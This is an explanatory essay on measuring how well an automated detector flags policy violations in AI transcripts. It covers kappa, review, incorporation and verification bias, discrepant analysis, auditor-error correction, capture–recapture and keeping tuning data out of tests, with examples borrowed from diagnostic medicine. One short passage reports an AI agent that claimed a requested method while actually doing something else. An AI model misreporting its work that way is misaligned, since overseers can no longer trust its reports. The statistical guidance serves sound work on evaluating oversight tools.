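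In the full set, the detector and the blind auditors agree on an estimated 240 violations and 9,504 harmless transcripts, so *p*ₒ is 0.9744. The detector flags 4% of transcripts and the auditors find violations in 3.36%, so *p*ₑ is 0.04 × 0.0336 + 0.96 × 0.9664, or 0.9291. Kappa is then 0.0453/0.0709, or 0.64. With informed auditors, *p*ₒ rises to 0.9821, *p*ₑ is 0.9273, and kappa is 0.75. Kappa needs the same weighting as recall. Without it, the raw sample of 1,200 would give a kappa of 0.69 for the blind auditors instead of 0.64.

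Raw agreement is almost useless when violations are rare. The company's detector agreed with the blind auditors on 97.4% of the transcripts, but a detector that never flagged anything would have agreed on 96.6%. Kappa would be zero for the second detector, but *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) notes that heavily skewed labels push kappa down, and adds a version adjusted for prevalence and bias. For yes-or-no questions, that version equals 2*p*ₒ − 1, where *p*ₒ is the raw agreement. It would be 0.95 for the company's detector and 0.93 for the one that never flags, so it barely separates them either.

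All measures of agreement also depend on how common the condition is. In a worked example from the FDA, a new test and an older, imperfect one give the same result for 95.9% of 220 people. With four times as many healthy people in the study and no change to either test, overall agreement rises to 97.5%, but the share of people positive on the older test who are also positive on the new one falls from 90.9% to 76.8%. The company therefore shouldn't compare kappas from two audits with different violation rates, and it should always publish the table of counts beside any summary figure.

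### The medical names for these faults

Diagnostic medicine has names for the ways an audit like this can go wrong. *Assessing risk of bias and applicability* (Reitsma, Rutjes and colleagues, 2022), a draft chapter of a handbook for reviewers of test accuracy studies, describes three that matter here.

Review bias, which comes from knowing the test result when applying the reference standard, produced the jump from 60% to 72% above.

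Incorporation bias can occur even when the auditors are blind, because the test result can become part of the reference standard after they finish. Suppose two blind auditors judge each transcript and the company lets the detector break ties. If they split on 30 of the 200 flagged transcripts, all 30 count as violations. If a third blind auditor would have found violations in only 15, the tie-break has added 7.5 percentage points to the detector's measured precision.

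Verification bias arises when the test result affects who gets checked. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among people who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity (recall) of 91%. Scaling each group's biopsy results up to the full group gives an estimated 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%. The company used the same correction to get from 92% to 71%.

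The correction assumes that only the test result influenced which transcripts were checked. Random sampling within the flagged and unflagged groups guarantees this, but letting auditors pick transcripts that look interesting would break the assumption.

The corrected estimate also becomes unstable when the auditors find few missed cases. In the scan example, finding one missed cancer instead of two would raise the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%. Cronin and Vickers also discuss a study of a test for the virus that causes cervical cancer. It reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because it found no missed cases, and finding just one would have cut that to 70%. In their simulations of a 5,000-person screening study that checked 10% of participants, the estimates were about as precise as those from a fully checked study of 100 people. Intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of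 the time did so only 77% of the time. The company's 10 missed violations are enough for a rough answer, since one more or fewer would move recall by about 2 points.

A related fault is differential verification, in which a case's test result determines which reference standard it gets. The company would make this mistake if it gave flagged transcripts to human experts and unflagged ones to a cheap LLM. If the LLM missed more violations than the experts would have, the detector's recall would look higher than it is. Reitsma and colleagues cite research linking this practice to diagnostic odds ratios up to 2.2 times as high. That ratio compares the odds of a positive result in people with and without the disease, so a higher ratio makes the test look better.

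### Standards for reporting and quality

The company can borrow from several medical standards, though none was written for LLM audits. STARD 2015, a checklist distributed by the EQUATOR Network, sets out what a report of a diagnostic accuracy study should contain. A 2025 extension, STARD-AI, adds AI-specific items. The review *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* says these additions make the checklist long enough to discourage some users, and that STARD-AI lacks detailed instructions for authors.

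According to the University of Bristol, the assessment tool QUADAS-3 appeared in February 2026 and covers the risk of bias in four areas: the participants, the test, the target condition and the analysis. Someone deciding whether to trust the company's 71% could use the same four areas to ask how the company chose the transcripts, whether it fixed the detector's settings in advance, how auditors decided what counted as a violation, and whether the calculation accounted for the sampling.

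When the comparison isn't with a true reference standard, the FDA also wants results described as "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement" rather than sensitivity and specificity. LLM audits seldom do this. Blind auditors make mistakes, so the company can claim only that the detector flagged an estimated 71% of the transcripts in which blind auditors would find a violation.

### Correcting for the auditors' own errors

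If the company knows how often its auditors are wrong, it can try to correct for that. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends having people label a separate calibration set, measuring the LLM judge's sensitivity and specificity on it, and adjusting the results. If an auditor with sensitivity *s* and specificity *t* finds violations in a share *q* of the transcripts, the standard estimate of the true share is

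(*q* + *t* − 1) / (*s* + *t* − 1).

Suppose the company's auditor catches 90% of violations and correctly passes 99.5% of harmless transcripts. The estimated violation rate among unflagged transcripts falls from 1% to 0.56%, precision rises to 66%, and recall rises from 71% to 83%. If the auditor passes only 99% of harmless transcripts, its false alarms alone would account for all 10 violations, and the estimated recall would be 100%.

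Half a percentage point of specificity therefore matters more than the anchoring in the example above. Measuring specificity that precisely would take thousands of harmless transcripts with reliable labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrected estimates and their intervals can become unstable when the calibration set is small. The formula also assumes that the auditor is equally accurate on flagged and unflagged transcripts, which is doubtful, since violations the detector missed are probably harder for the auditor too. With only 10 positives, the company would do better to have experts re-examine all of them, along with some of the transcripts the auditor passed.

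### Estimating what an open-ended search missed

Some audits have no list of cases to sample. For example, the detector and the auditors might each search a large codebase for security flaws when nobody knows how many exist. These searches often miss flaws. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), models typically found only three or four vulnerabilities in files that contained nine, although they did much better on files with one.

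Capture–recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals, estimates the total from the overlap between two searches. Let the detector find *n*₁ true issues and the auditors *n*₂, with *m* issues found by both. If the detector found a share *m*/*n*₂ of the auditors' issues, it presumably found about the same share of all *N* issues. Setting *n*₁/*N* equal to *m*/*n*₂ gives

*N* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*.

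Suppose the detector finds 60 true issues, blind auditors find 50, and 30 of these are found by both. The estimated total is 60 × 50/30, or 100. Together they found 80 different issues, so about 20 remain, and the detector's recall is about 60%. Even if the method's assumptions hold, the 95% interval for the total is roughly 84 to 116.

If the auditors see the detector's list first, they might find 55 issues, 45 of them already on the list. The estimated total drops to 60 × 55/45, or about 73. The detector's recall now appears to be 82%, and only about 3 issues seem to remain. But the two searches have found 70 different issues, 10 fewer than before.

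The method assumes that the searches are independent, so the auditors are no more likely to find an issue the detector found than one it missed. Blinding stops the auditors from copying the detector, but it doesn't make the searches independent, because some issues are easier for everyone to find. Suppose there are 100 issues, half easy and half hard. The detector finds 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, and the blind auditors find 90% and 10%. They still find 60 and 50 issues, but they now share 42, so the estimated total is 71 instead of 100. This is as far off as the estimate with exposed auditors, even though no verdict has leaked.

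Searchers with different specialities cause the opposite error. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) drew its vulnerabilities from bug bounties, hired penetration testers and the company's own engineers, and notes that each source tends to find certain kinds of flaw. Two such sources would overlap less than independent ones, so the estimate would be too high. Overlooking matches between the two lists also raises the estimate. If 5 of the 30 shared issues were missed, it would rise from 100 to 120.

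The organisers can't tell from two lists alone how dependent the searches were. Estimating easy and hard issues separately would correct the estimate in the example above, but the two searches share only one or two hard issues, too few for a reliable estimate. The organisers could instead plant known issues and see how many each search finds, provided the planted issues are about as hard to find as the real ones. If they can do neither, and the detector and auditors are similar models, they should treat the estimate as a probable minimum.

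Organisers should also check that someone actually ran the calculation. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) describes an AI agent that was told to use capture–recapture to estimate how many unique documents several overlapping sources held. The agent named the method but instead scaled up a small sample, and it didn't use the document fingerprints that would have shown the overlap. A repaired version came closer but still overestimated the total.

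### Re-examining only the disagreements

The company's detector and blind auditors disagree on 90 transcripts: 80 flags that the auditors rejected and 10 violations that the detector missed. Having an expert review only those 90, and not the other 1,110, favours the detector even when the expert is impartial. Medical researchers call this discrepant analysis, or discrepant resolution.

Reviewing only the cases where the detector and the auditors disagree can raise their measured agreement but cannot lower it. Nobody rechecks the cases where they agreed but were both wrong, so those stay in the table as successes.

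In the FDA's example of 220 people, the two tests disagree about 9. A perfect reference test agrees with the new test on 8 of them, and revising the table to match raises agreement from 95.9% to 99.5%. The new test's sensitivity then appears to be 45/46, or 98%. But both tests were also wrong about 7 other people, 6 of whom had the disease, so the true sensitivity is 44/51, or 86%.

According to the guidance, even settling the disagreements by coin toss would raise the apparent agreement. For the company, a coin toss would turn about 40 of the 80 rejected flags into violations and clear about 5 of the 10 missed violations, so the detector would seem to have improved greatly.

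| How the company settles the results | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Blind judgements, unrevised | 60% | 71% |
| Coin toss for each disagreement | 80% | 87% |
| Expert re-examines disagreements only | 66% | 77% |
| Expert re-examines disagreements and a random sample of agreements | 60% | 69% |

The last two rows assume a careful expert who decides that 12 of the 80 rejected flags were violations after all, and that 2 of the 10 missed violations were harmless. For the final row, the expert also re-examines 60 of the 120 confirmed flags and 330 of the 990 unflagged transcripts that the auditors had passed. The expert judges 6 of the 60 harmless, which scales up to 12 of the 120 and cancels the gain in precision. The expert also finds a violation in 1 of the 330, which scales up to 3 of the 990.

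That single violation is weak evidence, since it is consistent with up to about 17 violations in the 990 transcripts. The company could have the expert read more of them, focusing on those the auditors had rated as suspicious and weighting the results to correct for that focus.

The argument over discrepant analysis grew out of DNA tests for infections. Hadgu (2001), in *Discrepant analysis*, called the method biased and unscientific, and disputed the claim that it estimates specificity with less bias than a comparison with laboratory culture. The review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* says that researchers typically advise against it. Its users are right that comparing a good test with a worse one can make the good test look less accurate than it is, but the FDA knows of no valid way to estimate accuracy by resolving disagreements alone. It wants the resolver to be a reference standard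 and at least some of the agreements to be checked too.

Investigating disagreements still helps explain why the detector fails. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* shows how to report such an investigation. It reports the results of extra tests on samples where the panel and the comparison method differed, but does not use those results to recalculate the panel's performance.

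The same problem occurs in research on LLMs. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) used a group of four models to relabel examples from existing datasets. Two experts then re-examined the examples where the models disagreed with the original label, reading them in shuffled order without seeing either label. Where the models agreed with the original label, the researchers accepted it as correct. On one summarisation dataset, the models disagreed with 39.4% of the original labels, and the experts found that 16.9% of all the labels were wrong. The models' apparent accuracy therefore rose from 60.6% to 77.5%. This is good evidence that the dataset contains many errors, and the true number may well be higher, because nobody checked for errors that the models shared with the original labels. The 77.5% is less certain for the same reason.

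### What adjudicators should see

An adjudicator who knows which side came from the detector can defer to it or hold it to a stricter standard. Removing the names isn't enough to hide the source, because the detector is the side alleging a violation in 80 of the company's 90 disagreements. An adjudicator who always guessed that the side alleging a violation was the detector would be right 89% of the time. The detector's writing style could also reveal which side it is.

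The adjudicator should therefore start with the same evidence as a blind auditor, without seeing anyone's conclusion. The company should shuffle the disagreements with the sampled agreements, so that a transcript's presence in the pile doesn't reveal that the auditors disagreed about it. If the adjudicator wants to see the arguments, the case manager can rewrite them in one format, remove the sources and supply them after the adjudicator's first answer is locked. The adjudicator also has to be more reliable than the auditors, through greater expertise, better evidence or more time, because otherwise adjudication only adds another opinion of the same quality.

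*DyMT-ESB* (2026) shows how much a visible verdict can raise agreement at this stage. Annotators first judged independently whether chatbot replies showed social bias, and their majority label matched an LLM judge's 79% of the time, with a kappa of 0.31. They then reviewed only the replies where they had disagreed with the judge, this time seeing its label and reasoning, and decided whether the label was acceptable. Agreement rose to 97% and kappa to 0.91. Some annotators may have noticed real mistakes, but the procedure combined an informed review with discrepant analysis, both of which favoured the judge. The researchers say that the second figures do not measure independent agreement, and use them only to describe ambiguous cases.

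*MIRROR* (2026) began with a better order of work. One of the researchers labelled 420 benchmark items with the automated scores hidden, then reconciled the 42 disagreements in a separate pass and concluded that only one was a genuine error in the automatic labels. Most of the others were parsing errors. This is reassuring about the disagreements, but an error rate of 1 in 420 also assumes that the 378 agreements were all correct. The researchers also had five people label 600 items blind, and all five agreed on 85.5% of them.

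In a cleaner design, two blind auditors judge every transcript, and the adjudicator reviews the cases on which they disagree. The detector's output then doesn't affect which cases are reviewed again. Adjudication can raise or lower the detector's score, and the company can use the settled judgements to calculate precision and recall. This design requires another 1,200 readings, and the adjudicator should still check some of the cases on which both auditors agreed.

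### Keeping tuning cases out of the test

The audit gives the company's engineers 1,200 judged transcripts, which they will want to use to improve the detector. Suppose they study the 10 missed violations and add rules that catch all of them. The new detector's measured recall on the same pack is then 100%. But if the rules catch none of the other 86 or so violations that the old detector missed, its real recall is 250/336, or 74%.

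Choosing the detector's threshold, the score at which it raises a flag, causes a milder version of the same problem. Reitsma and colleagues explain that researchers often pick the threshold that performs best on their own data. That threshold's advantage is partly luck, so it usually does worse on new patients. They say the bias is smaller when a study has at least 100 people with the condition and 100 without. The company's pack has 130 violations, but the effect of lowering the threshold depends mainly on the 10 in the unflagged sample.

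The company could split the pack at random before anyone looks at the results, using one half for tuning and the other for scoring. Related transcripts, such as those from one customer or one repeated task, should stay in the same half, or the engineers will tune the detector on near-copies of the transcripts used to score it. But splitting the pack makes the recall estimate less precise. With 5 violations in 500 unflagged transcripts, the interval for recall widens from 58–84% to about 52–88%. It is usually better to score the current detector on the whole pack, release the pack to the engineers, and draw a new pack for the next version.
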